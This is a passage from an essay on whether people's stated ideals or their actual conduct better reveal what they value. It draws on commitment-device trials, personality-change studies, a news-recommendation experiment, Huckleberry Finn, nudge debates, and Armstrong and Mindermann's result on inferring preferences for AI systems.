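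### Paying to be held to a plan

People who foresee their lapses can use a commitment device. Caplan expected that most wouldn't, but economists have since tested several of these devices on people's own money and habits.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) describe a trial with a bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*. The bank offered 710 clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had chosen, and 28 per cent opened one. After a year, the average savings of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had grown by 81 percentage points more than those of a control group.

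Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a contract to help them quit. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent signed, but smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group. If this difference was entirely due to the people who signed, the contract made about one in four of them stop smoking. The difference persisted in surprise tests six months later.

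Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, offered cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, a choice between money they would get only if they were sober and money with no conditions. Over half were willing to give up some money to have the incentive to stay sober. Such incentives reduced daytime drinking, but the drivers drank about as much overall.

People can act on their ideals more easily with phones, because setting a limit takes only a few taps. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment in which American smartphone users could set time limits on particular apps. Having this option reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent, although the researchers didn't pay them to set any limits.

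Other devices hurt the people who choose them. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested an account in the Philippines whose holders promised to make regular deposits and set their own penalty for missing them. Savings rose on average, but 55 per cent of the account holders defaulted and lost money. They had probably expected to be more disciplined than they were, or had chosen penalties too small to make them keep up the deposits.

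Some smokers agreed to put their savings at risk, which counts against the view that people express regret only because it is expected. A smoker who only wanted sympathy could complain about his habit without risking any money. But 89 per cent of the smokers turned down the offer, and the trials don't rule out other motives. For instance, a woman who locks up her savings may be keeping them from her husband.

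### Why few people sign, and why some signatures mean little

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, notes that when experiments offer people a way to commit themselves, usually only a minority take it, and people will rarely pay much to do so. Outside experiments, he finds very few commitment arrangements that behavioural economists or their students didn't help to set up. He argues that refusing to commit can be sensible even for someone who knows she procrastinates.

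He imagines a worker who loses $5 a day in employer contributions until she spends an hour joining the pension scheme. That hour is worth between nothing and $40 to her, depending on how busy she is, and $20 on average. She gives later costs 70 per cent of the weight she gives today's. If she binds herself to joining tomorrow, she should expect the hour to cost her $20.

If she stays flexible, she will wait for a day when the hour is worth less than about $15. By Laibson's formula, the hour and the lost contributions will together cost her about $16 on average. A perfectly patient person would wait for a day when the hour was worth less than $20, at an average total cost of $15. Procrastination therefore costs her only about $1, and binding herself to tomorrow would cost her about $4 more than staying flexible.

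Setting up a contract also takes time and may cost money. People who underestimate their present bias see little reason to sign one. Tom won't agree to a fine for missing his swim if he is sure he will go. Low take-up therefore doesn't show that people care little about their plans, since some want to be free to change the day and others don't expect to fail.

People may also get the restrictions they want without buying a contract. Laibson (2018) argues in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that some people choose private institutions that will restrict them, either because they know they are present-biased or because the members of those institutions seem to do well. Someone who takes a job with a compulsory pension might be choosing it for one of these reasons, or might simply like the job.

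High take-up can be misleading too. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Some contracts rewarded members only if they went often enough, and others only if they stayed below a certain number of visits. Members could have had at least as much money with no conditions, so the only reason to choose a contract was to influence their own behaviour.

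Many people chose a contract to exercise more often, and those contracts did increase exercise. But about half of them also chose a contract to exercise less often. Hardly anyone can want to be held to both, so some of them probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or said yes because they thought a good participant would.

Choosing a contract also had little connection to being present-biased. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of this bias, demand for the contracts fell. They estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall, and that a simple payment for each visit would have been a better way to get the same increase in exercise.

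Signing up is therefore weaker evidence of an ideal than it seems. The gym contracts would have been better evidence if people had reliably refused the ones that paid them to stay away. The smoking trial is more convincing because smokers had to put in their own money for months and the effect outlasted the contract. But even a smoker who quits for good may just want to avoid lung cancer, rather than live up to an ideal.

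### Acting on a value, or on a taste one would like to have

Ideals may have more influence on ordinary behaviour than on contracts. In *Walking the talk*, Sheldon and Krieger (2014) asked 1,992 American students to rate from 1 to 5 how important various aims were to them, and then asked how much they actually worked on each. Psychologists call some of these aims intrinsic, such as helping people, close relationships and personal growth, and others extrinsic, such as money, admiration and an attractive image. Sheldon and Krieger then asked 2,975 lawyers the same questions.

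| Group and type of aim | Importance | Effort | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, intrinsic | 4.49 | 4.08 | 0.41 |
| Students, extrinsic | 3.89 | 3.62 | 0.27 |
| Lawyers, intrinsic | 4.12 | 3.63 | 0.49 |
| Lawyers, extrinsic | 3.22 | 2.92 | 0.30 |

Both groups fell further short of their intrinsic aims, which sound nobler, than of their extrinsic ones, as Hanson would expect. But the gaps were small, and both groups reported working harder on intrinsic aims. In each group, people who rated intrinsic aims as more important relative to extrinsic ones also tended to report putting more of their effort into them, with a correlation of about 0.7.

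The ratings probably make people look more consistent than they are, because people rated their own effort soon after rating the importance of the same aims. Someone who had just given "helping those who need help" a 5 for importance might have been reluctant to give her efforts a 2. Sheldon and Krieger point out that earlier research found a weaker link between values and behaviour when people reported on specific actions. They also note that people with limited time can fall short of their values without being hypocrites.

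Wheeler and DeMarree, who found that people often want attitudes they don't have, also studied whether those desired attitudes influence what people do. In one study, people's ideal attitude to McDonald's helped predict how often they intended to eat there, even after the researchers controlled for how much they actually liked it. Because people can easily exaggerate their intentions, another study used real coffee.

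Participants first chose how much sweetener and creamer they wanted. Those who liked coffee asked for less, while those who wanted to like it more than they did asked for more, especially if they were committed to changing their taste. Among committed participants, those who wanted to like coffee more also drank more of it, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

These people resemble Jane, who promises herself chocolate to get through a symphony. They sweetened the coffee so that they could do what coffee drinkers do. An economist who knew only their orders would correctly conclude that they like sweet, milky drinks, but would miss why some of them ordered them.

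Wheeler and DeMarree asked people what they thought of the death penalty and what they would like to think of it, then showed them invented studies of whether it reduces crime. The more people wanted to favour the death penalty, the more convincing they found the study that supported it, particularly if they were committed to that attitude. People can therefore act on an ideal by judging evidence unfairly, so acting on an ideal may not make them wiser.

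### Trying to become a different person

Baranski, Gardiner and colleagues (2021) surveyed 13,278 students in 56 countries for *Who in the World Is Trying to Change Their Personality Traits?* About 60 per cent said they were trying to change their personality. They most often mentioned becoming calmer or less anxious, followed by becoming more organised and hard-working, and becoming more outgoing.

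Agreeing to try can achieve little, however, unless people follow through. *You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2019) tracked 377 students for 15 weeks. Each week the students could accept small challenges suited to the trait they wanted to change. For example, someone who wanted to be more outgoing might agree to say hello to a cashier. Students who completed more challenges changed more in the direction they wanted. Those who accepted challenges but didn't complete them got no benefit, and may have moved slightly the other way.

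This is roughly what both sides of the argument should expect. Some people with an ideal do the work and change, while others enjoy making the resolution and do nothing more. Asking people in the first week who they want to be might not reveal which group they belong to.

When people try to change their personality, others can sometimes see the difference. Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, gave 1,523 people a smartphone app that coached them for three months. People who wanted more of a trait rated themselves about half a standard deviation higher on it by the end. Their friends, relatives and partners saw a smaller increase. The changes were still there three months after coaching ended.

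People who wanted less of a trait reported a similar change in themselves, but the people who knew them didn't reliably notice it. The participants may have felt different while behaving much as before, like Murdoch's M, or they may have seen the change they hoped for. The results for those who wanted more of a trait are hard to dismiss as talk, although people who download such an app and keep using it are probably more determined than most.

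In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 participants how much they wanted to change each of a range of traits, and asked 958 people who knew them well how much they wanted the participants to change. Both groups were less interested in changes to moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in changes to traits such as anxiety, sociability and productivity. If people formed ideals mainly to impress others, one might expect the participants to have said above all that they wanted to be more honest or kind.

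The pattern remained after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how people rated on each trait, so people's belief that they were already good enough doesn't fully explain it. But the pattern doesn't refute Hanson, because saying you want to be more honest hints that you tell lies, while saying you want to be less anxious reveals nothing embarrassing.

The result also matters for anyone who hopes that people would become better by becoming more like who they wish they were. Many would become calmer and get more done. A wish to be less anxious can be an ideal, but it may also be only a wish to stop feeling bad, and fulfilling it would not necessarily do anyone else much good.

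### Articles that people would ideally like to read

Most of these studies are about whether people pursue an ideal, but Khambatta and colleagues asked what happens when a machine is used to pursue it for them. They first had 898 people rate 52 posts about news articles, including how much they actually and ideally wanted to read each one. They then used these ratings to train one set of models to predict what a new person would actually want to read and another to predict what that person would ideally want to read.

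In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants looked at 42 of the posts and said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. For each participant, the models then ranked ten unseen articles. Some participants got a recommendation for the article they would most want to read, others for the one they would ideally most want to read, and the rest for an article picked at random.

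Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than the random one on every measure. The models of ideal and actual preferences picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 participants for whom they picked different ones. For instance, the ideal-preference model was more likely than the actual-preference model to recommend tips on personal finance, and less likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

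Participants could choose the recommended article or a random one from the ten. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen, and rated it on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Matched to actual preference | Matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
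| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service each month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Having everyone read the article helped make the comparison fair, because otherwise the ratings of the worthier articles would have come mostly from people who were already keen to read them. But it also means that many participants felt better off after reading an article they had just turned down, and on a real app Ruth would never have opened hers.

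People may also have had to give up unusually little for this improvement. When Khambatta and colleagues checked their models on the first group, the two recommendations differed by about 15 points out of 100 in how much people ideally wanted to read them, but by only about 4 points in how much they actually wanted to. So the typical participant was not giving up something she badly wanted. Ruth might be less grateful if the housing report replaced a story she had been waiting for all day.

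It is hard to tell whether people endorsed the worthier articles or just gave the respectable answer. Anyone who has just read about personal finance and is asked "did this make you better off?" knows what a sensible person would say. The payments were also hypothetical, so people could promise an extra 35 cents a month without having to pay it.

However, at least part of the difference was probably sincere. Participants admitted that they enjoyed the worthier articles less, whereas people who only wanted to look serious could have said that they enjoyed them more, and chosen them more often. Participants also credited the company with having their interests at heart, which does little for their own image.

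Even if a reader sincerely says she feels better off, the reason may be that an article taught her how to save on her mortgage, not that she was thinking about the kind of reader she would like to be. Researchers could separate practical benefits from ideals by comparing useful articles with ones that are merely admirable, such as a long report on a distant war.

Among participants who turned down the recommended article, those who then read the worthier kind said they were more likely to read similar articles in future than those who read the tempting kind. This result is more encouraging for people who hope to bring Ruth's reading closer to her ideal, but Khambatta and colleagues hadn't predicted it, and the evidence for it was borderline. They could test it by giving people a month of each service, charging them real money to continue, and seeing what they read afterwards.

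## Whether the ideal or the conduct deserves more trust

Ruth's ideal is respectable, so it is easy to prefer it to her clicks, but Huckleberry Finn's ideal is much harder to defend. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy floating down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. As they approach free territory, Huck starts to feel guilty because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never done him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. On the way he meets two slave-hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. He tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and goes back to the raft ashamed that he hadn't "the spunk of a rabbit".

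Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape slavery, yet wishes he were the kind of boy who would have turned him in. His shame is good evidence that he holds this ideal, but few readers today wish he had lived up to it.

### A boy who acts better than he believes

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes Huck's struggle as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, meaning any fellow-feeling. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Huck can explain what he owes Miss Watson, but when Jim calls him his only friend, he loses his resolve and paddles more slowly, without thinking of an argument for helping Jim. People often trust ideals more than impulses because they can give reasons for their ideals, but Huck's reasons are bad ones that he learned in a place where people owned slaves.

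Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, had a similar conflict and resolved it the other way. He praised his SS generals for having seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side and "remained decent fellows". He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor put down to a divided mind. Bennett thinks Himmler kept some human sympathy and overrode it on principle.

Bennett doesn't conclude that people should always follow their feelings over their principles. A mother who can't bear her sick child's screams may keep the doctor away. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and feel little for anyone. He recommends checking principles against sympathies, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a near-pacifist. Huck never thinks of doing this, and decides to give up on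 morality and do "whichever come handiest at the time".

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck deserves more credit. She calls his case inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's own judgement. If he were only soft-hearted, as Bennett supposes, he would have done right by accident. In the reading she prefers, Huck gradually notices on the raft, without ever thinking about it, that Jim is a person like himself. They share a language and the same superstitions, and Huck is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. Huck can't hand Jim over largely because he has come to see him as a person, which is also why handing him over would be wrong.

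If Arpaly is right, Huck's conduct reflects something true that his ideal leaves out. This is awkward for the early theories of Frankfurt and Watson, since on both of them Huck's wish to turn Jim in would represent his own point of view. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, propose asking instead how deep the motives behind an action lie and how well they fit with the rest of the person's character.

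But Huck doesn't always act well. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, points to the last part of the novel, where a family is holding Jim in a cabin and Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily free him. Instead, the boys spend three weeks staging an escape modelled on romantic novels. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and hide a piece of brass in Jim's food that badly damages his teeth. Huck is delighted with how well the brass worked. Even on the raft, he felt sorry for the stranger who owned Jim's children, but not for the children. Clarke concludes that Huck's principles have shaped his sympathies too much for those sympathies to reliably correct his principles. He thinks Huck needed to deliberate consciously about right and wrong. This is a strong objection to trusting conduct in general, although Huck could still have seen Jim as a person on the raft and stopped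 seeing him that way later.

Arpaly also gives an example closer to Ruth. Flaubert's Madame Bovary takes up charity after her first affair ends, sewing clothes for the poor and sending firewood to women in childbirth, but loses interest in orphans when her next lover appears. Arpaly thinks Madame Bovary is in love with the romance of morality. Ruth might similarly love the thought of herself with a serious newspaper and care very little about housing.

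### Ideals learned from shame, and desires that fit the circumstances

Other people can teach a person an ideal that serves them and not her. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that a good wife never contradicts her husband. She argues with hers when he is wrong about money, and afterwards wishes she were someone who could keep quiet. Like Huck, she behaves better than she would if she followed her ideal.

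She may not even care about the ideal. It may be only an attitude she grew up with, the kind Watson refused to count as a value. Rudy-Hiller's *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* discusses a man who thinks he cares about chastity but avoids sex only because of his puritan upbringing. Rudy-Hiller adapts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. For example, someone who has kept kosher since childhood may suddenly realise that the rules mean nothing to him.

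People are still responsible for what they do in the grip of a norm. Rudy-Hiller imagines a Huck who overcomes his reluctance and turns Jim in. He argues that we would blame this Huck even though the boy had acted against everything he really cared about.

Oppression and poverty can distort desires too. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unintentionally adjust to what they think they can get. A girl in a village with no secondary school may stop wanting to go to one. An official who relied on either her choices or her stated wishes would conclude that she didn't need a school.

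Elster didn't think everyone who wants less has fooled herself. Someone who deliberately trains himself to live without luxuries, as the Stoics recommended, knows what he is giving up, whereas the girl may not know she has given anything up.

If she wished she wanted to study, that would be a reason to doubt her indifference. But circumstances can limit ideals in the same way, and she may never picture herself as anything but a good wife and mother. So an observer who found no dissatisfaction in her could not assume that her life suited her.

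### Whose values the "true self" has

Arpaly and Schroeder called Huck "a good boy with his heart in the right place". Many readers would agree, and would say he showed who he really was when he lied to the slave-hunters. Psychologists have studied how people make such judgements.

In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe gave people descriptions of someone who had changed for the better or for the worse. Participants then said whether the change came from his true self, meaning the deepest part of him, or from a surface self learned from others. They were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the true self than changes for the worse. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the study with 803 Americans and found the same pattern, but the effect was smaller, at 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 in the original.

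In a second study and its repeat, participants were more likely to see the true self in changes that fitted their own political values. The effect was small in the original (0.04) and larger in the repeat (0.35).

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues describe a study in which participants read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but wanted to sleep with other men. Liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, and conservatives the belief. Both groups had the same information about him, so something else must explain the difference.

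De Freitas and colleagues found that even Americans who had a low opinion of people in general believed that people's true selves are good. The belief was about as strong in Russia, Singapore and Colombia as in the United States. People apply the same reasoning to countries. Participants who read about a country with some good laws and some bad ones tended to think the good laws reflected its true nature.

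*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2015) reports that an observer's moral views also affect what she thinks someone values and whether she thinks he has been weak-willed. A slave-owner who read about Huck would probably have agreed with Huck that he was a decent boy who lacked the courage to do his duty.

Someone who says Ruth "really" prefers careful reporting may therefore mainly be showing that he thinks careful reporting is good. These experiments support Alexander's suspicion that people who argue about a drinker's real preference disagree about which part of him deserves sympathy. The same caution applies to Ruth's own opinion, because people also tend to think well of their own true selves.

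The experiments concern what people believe about true selves, so they don't prove that nobody has one. Most of the examples were about morality or politics, and people may judge a taste for gossip differently. But the experiments are a good reason not to settle a disagreement about Ruth by asking which of her preferences seems more like the real her.

### The rational agent inside the person

In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin feared that governments could use the idea of a real self to justify coercion. He wrote that people who want to be their own masters come to think of themselves as having a higher, rational self and a lower self full of passing desires. A ruler can then claim to know what everyone's higher self wants, and force people to do it in the name of their own freedom.

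Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to coerce people for their own good, but he objected to telling them that they had therefore chosen it. He called this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what a person would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses.

Berlin's objection applies most directly to idealised preferences, which other people have to work out on a person's behalf. Nobody is impersonating Ruth when she herself says that she would ideally like to read about housing. But she hasn't said that anyone may hide the divorce story from her, and an editor who hides it shouldn't tell her that she asked him to.

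Economists have had a milder version of this argument about "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein discuss a cafeteria manager who can get people to eat more fruit by changing how she displays the food. They want her to make her customers better off "as judged by themselves". Economists who agree have to explain how a choice can be a mistake. According to *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, they want to do this without imposing their own values or giving up choices as a guide to well-being. Many of them say that a choice is a mistake if it goes against the chooser's true preferences.

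In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches traces the argument using the example of Joe, an imaginary customer choosing between cake and fruit. Daniel Hausman supposes that Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, and concludes that Joe truly prefers fruit.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reply that Joe may also value small pleasures and think that there is a time to be spontaneous. He then has to decide whether today is a day for sticking to his resolution, and his answer will depend on what he is paying attention to. He thinks about how good the cake would taste when it is in front of him, and regrets eating it when he sees his waist in the mirror. Anyone who says that Joe knows his true preference at the mirror has to explain what mistake he made in the cafeteria.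 Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists have simply assumed that Joe contains a rational agent with settled preferences, and that his psychology prevents him from acting on them.

Even if Joe did contain a perfectly rational self, it is unclear why he should obey it. Enoch and Rosati raised the same question about better-informed selves. Fanciullo adds, in *On Sense and Preference*, that Joe could get everything his perfectly rational self wanted and feel indifferent or even upset.

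### How much people value self-control

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges towards healthy living with what they call the New Year's Resolution Test. They ask how many people vow to smoke more, drink more martinis or eat more doughnuts next year. They assume hardly anyone does, and that people would therefore welcome help with their resolutions.

To find out how much people identify with their resolutions, researchers asked 240 people in the UK how well they recognised themselves in 32 statements, half in favour of self-control and half in favour of spontaneity. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely well").

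| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| I wish I took more exercise | 5.16 |
| It is important to stick to long-term plans | 4.90 |
| It is important to be able to resist temptation | 4.79 |
| I often regret ordering dessert | 2.71 |
| An occasional break from exercise does no harm | 5.39 |
| Occasional treats make me happy, even if they are unhealthy | 5.87 |

The researchers combined the 24 statements about everyday life into one scale from 1 (entirely for spontaneity) to 7 (entirely for self-control), with 4 as neutral. The average was 4.17. Judgements for spontaneity were about as common and as strong as judgements for self-control. More people leaned towards self-control, but a large minority leaned towards spontaneity.

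Most participants thought that plans matter and that it is fine to break them now and then, so it is hard to assume that everyone who breaks a resolution wants help to keep it. However, the balance of answers depends partly on which statements the researchers chose, and they didn't recruit a representative sample.

Before rating the statements, half of the participants described a meal they had enjoyed and half described something healthy they had been pleased to do. Which of these they described made no significant difference to their ratings overall. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden might have expected a bigger effect, although remembering a meal is not much like having a cake in front of you.

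Some of the statements in favour of spontaneity were themselves ideals. Participants could say that they wished they felt less bad about lazing around, or cared less about being in good shape. A person's ideal can therefore be more indulgent than their conduct. For example, a man who goes to the gym every morning may wish he were the kind of person who could stay in bed.

### What defenders of true preferences can keep

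DesRoches thinks that Joe can have a true preference without a perfectly rational agent inside him. Suppose Joe is committed to his health. He thinks he has good reasons to value it, he feels good about it, and he keeps valuing it from one situation to the next. If he makes an eating plan that fits this commitment, the choices that follow the plan express what DesRoches calls values-based preferences.

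DesRoches uses an argument from the philosopher David Gauthier to show how Joe could be making a mistake when he eats the cake. Joe will have lunch at the cafeteria 100 times. Each time, at the counter, he would like cake that day and fruit on the other 99 days. If he acts on this every day, he will eat 100 slices of cake. But even at the counter he would rather have 100 pieces of fruit than 100 slices of cake.

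This is a good answer to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden because it doesn't favour the Joe at the mirror over the Joe in the cafeteria, who also dislikes where his choices are leading. Similarly, Ruth may want gossip tonight and reporting on every other night. If she would rather have a year of reporting than a year of gossip, even when she is about to open the divorce story, she is failing by standards she holds at that moment. If she would happily choose a year of gossip then, this argument gives her no reason to stop.

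In DesRoches's view, Joe doesn't have to eat fruit every day. He can have cake when he wants it so much that he would be willing to give in to every craving that strong, so he might eat cake at weddings and fruit at work. He can also reconsider his commitment altogether. DesRoches admits that people sometimes do worse by their own standards when they satisfy a values-based preference, so a manager who knew all about Joe's values would still have to decide whether to nudge him on a particular day.

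But someone can be committed in this way to an ideal that harms her. The woman who wishes she never contradicted her husband may think she has good reasons for it, feel proud when she succeeds, and keep trying for forty years.

Engelen and Ivanković, in *What I Really, Really Want*, give a more general defence. They argue that we can't make sense of autonomy unless some preferences are more a person's own than others. If someone wants to sing in a band but never gets round to practising, we want to be able to say that she isn't leading the life she wants. If we treated all her preferences alike, we could say only that she wanted to stay on the sofa more, just as we could say only that Frankfurt's unwilling addict wanted the drug more.

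We would lose something important if we gave up the idea that some of a person's preferences are truly their own, but we can keep it without supposing that outsiders are good at telling which ones those are. Engelen and Ivanković think that governments can find out well enough from surveys and statistics, and that a mistaken nudge does little harm because anyone can ignore it. This is less reassuring when the nudge is a default. Beshears and colleagues found that far more workers saved for retirement when their employers enrolled them automatically. If many people stay with whatever they are given, an official who has misjudged their preferences may hear very few complaints.

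### How to tell whether an ideal is trustworthy

DesRoches looks for stability in an ideal, as do Engelen and Ivanković. This sensibly excludes a resolution that someone makes during a hangover and forgets within days. But a stable ideal can still be a bad one, as Himmler's was, since he had been a Nazi since 1923. People can also be right to change their ideals, as Owen was when he changed his mind about war. Testing for stability is also unfair to new ideals. Jane, for instance, may revise her idea of what she is listening for in a symphony every few weeks.

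An ideal's origin can also be a reason to doubt it, as it would be if Ruth's came from her father's mockery. But she may find a better reason for it. A child can learn to be honest because he fears a beating, and have excellent reasons for honesty at forty. A good impulse can also arise from chance circumstances, as Huck's did when he got to know Jim because they both happened to be running away.

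A person's endorsement of an ideal is better evidence after they have lived by it than before, because by then they know what it is like. The love of running that Katsafanas acquired would pass this test, but Madame Bovary's charity would not. However, people can get used to almost anything, including life in the sect that Jane might have joined.

Elster suggested a way to tell learning from adaptation. Suppose a man prefers the country, moves to the city and comes to prefer that. If he moves back and soon prefers the country again, he was probably just adapting to wherever he lived, since he should still prefer cities if he had learned something about them. Ruth could try something similar by blocking the gossip pages for three months, reading the housing reports and then removing the block. If she still chose to read some reporting, and was glad she did, she would have good reason to trust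 her ideal. If she went straight back to gossip with relief, she might reasonably drop the ideal.

These tests are useful for Ruth because her reading habits mainly affect her, but they would be little use to Huck. A slave-owner could hold his ideals all his life, examine where they came from, try living without slaves and be glad to go back to owning them. Bennett's advice to check one's principles against one's sympathies is more promising, but it works only for people whose sympathies extend to those they are harming. Huck would have done better to ask Jim what he thought of Miss Watson's right to own him.

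## What can be inferred about values from behaviour

Huck could have asked Jim what he thought, but the company behind Ruth's app mostly has a record of what she tapped and when. Many AI systems learn about people from such records, and anyone who builds such a system has to decide how to infer what people value from what they do.

Someone who scrolls through a video app in bed from eleven at night until two in the morning may like scrolling more than sleep, or may care more about sleep and be bad at stopping. Their behaviour depends on both what they value and how they make decisions, but the app's log records only the behaviour. Inferring either one from the log requires knowing something about the other.

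A helpful app would find Leo more videos if he likes scrolling, and would help him stop if he would rather sleep.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set the problem out formally. They use a reward function, R, for what a person values. It gives a score between −1 and 1 to every action he could take in every situation. A planner, p, is his whole way of turning those values into action, including his biases and mistakes. His policy, π, is what he would do in each situation. An explanation fits his behaviour if

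p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming she already knows the whole of π. Even so, they prove that every possible reward function fits π when paired with the right planner, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the person values. Leo might care only about stamps, for example, and have a planner that produces his actual behaviour regardless.

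This limits what anyone can learn from conditional revealed preference, which looks at what people would do in other circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what a person would do in every circumstance and still can't identify R. Suppose the wealthy environmentalist stops sorting her rubbish when she hears that it all goes to the same landfill. To infer from this that she cares about the environment, we have to make the modest assumption that she responds sensibly to what she learns, which her behaviour can't establish.

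When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. By that measure, three absurd explanations of Leo's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation could be.

| What Leo values | How he decides |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | He follows a fixed routine, whatever he values |
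| Doing whatever he in fact does at each moment | He takes the action he values most |
| Not doing whatever he in fact does at each moment | He takes the action he values least |

Any explanation that fits Leo must contain enough information to reproduce his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces that behaviour. Each absurd explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest program.

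A sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it has to describe Leo's mistakes. One such explanation might be that he values sleep, likes videos a little less, and underestimates how long "one more" will take, especially when tired. Real biases have this kind of detail. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. Their results also assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write.

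They have a firmer result about opposites. If we take any explanation of Leo, reverse everything he values, and have him pursue the opposite of his values, the two changes cancel out and he behaves as before. The program is hardly any longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a man who loves his daughter from one who hates her and unfailingly does the opposite of what he wants.

A machine that tried to help Leo on this basis could do badly. Whatever it did, Leo might have values by which the result fell short of the best possible by at least half the largest shortfall any machine could cause.

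### The assumptions that do the work

In practice, people make this kind of inference all the time. Leo's wife hears him groan at the alarm and concludes that he wanted more sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can do this, and often agree with each other, because they share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is without assuming something more.

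Most people would assume that Leo is reasonably good at getting what he wants. This rules out the possibility that he secretly hates his daughter, but it doesn't settle whether he likes scrolling or is bad at stopping, because both are common among people who are fairly good at getting what they want. Alexander's two theories of the drinker differ in the same way, and his complaint that they describe the same facts is close to an informal version of this result.

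Designers of AI systems have tried several stronger assumptions. If they assume that Leo always chooses what he values most, they get revealed preference. A more common assumption is that he usually does, but sometimes slips at random. The probability that he chooses an option c is then proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

where U is how much he values the option and β is how reliable he is. Suppose that at midnight he keeps scrolling on nine nights out of ten. With β set at 1, a system would infer that he values scrolling above sleep by about 2.2 units, the natural logarithm of 9. If he makes the same mistake nearly every night, this model counts it as a strong preference.

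A designer could instead assume that Leo has a particular bias, such as the present bias that kept Ruth from the housing report, and so may scroll even though he values sleep more. Some researchers have built systems that estimate such biases and a person's preferences together. The evidence for a bias might be that on Sunday Leo sets his phone to lock at midnight on Wednesday. But the designer can infer from this only that Leo chooses differently on the two days, and has to assume that Wednesday's choice is the mistake.

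Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory. Habits, for example, save people the trouble of planning when time is short. A system built on this assumption would predict certain kinds of mistake from Leo, and would treat a choice he had thought about for a week as better evidence of what he values than one he made half asleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption may be enough to rule out the absurd explanations.

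It probably is, but it also favours one side of Leo. They say their approach links preferences to how people would act if they were "more thoughtful, reflective, and informed". These are idealised preferences, which again raises Carlsmith's question of why one procedure should have authority over the others. Leo may think he deliberates too much and that his unplanned evenings are his best.

Leo's answers to questions about what he values are also behaviour, so they are already part of π. "I wish I'd gone to bed" is evidence that he values sleep only if he is being honest and knows himself fairly well. Asking him is still useful, because assuming he is honest about it later is often safer than assuming he decides well at one in the morning.

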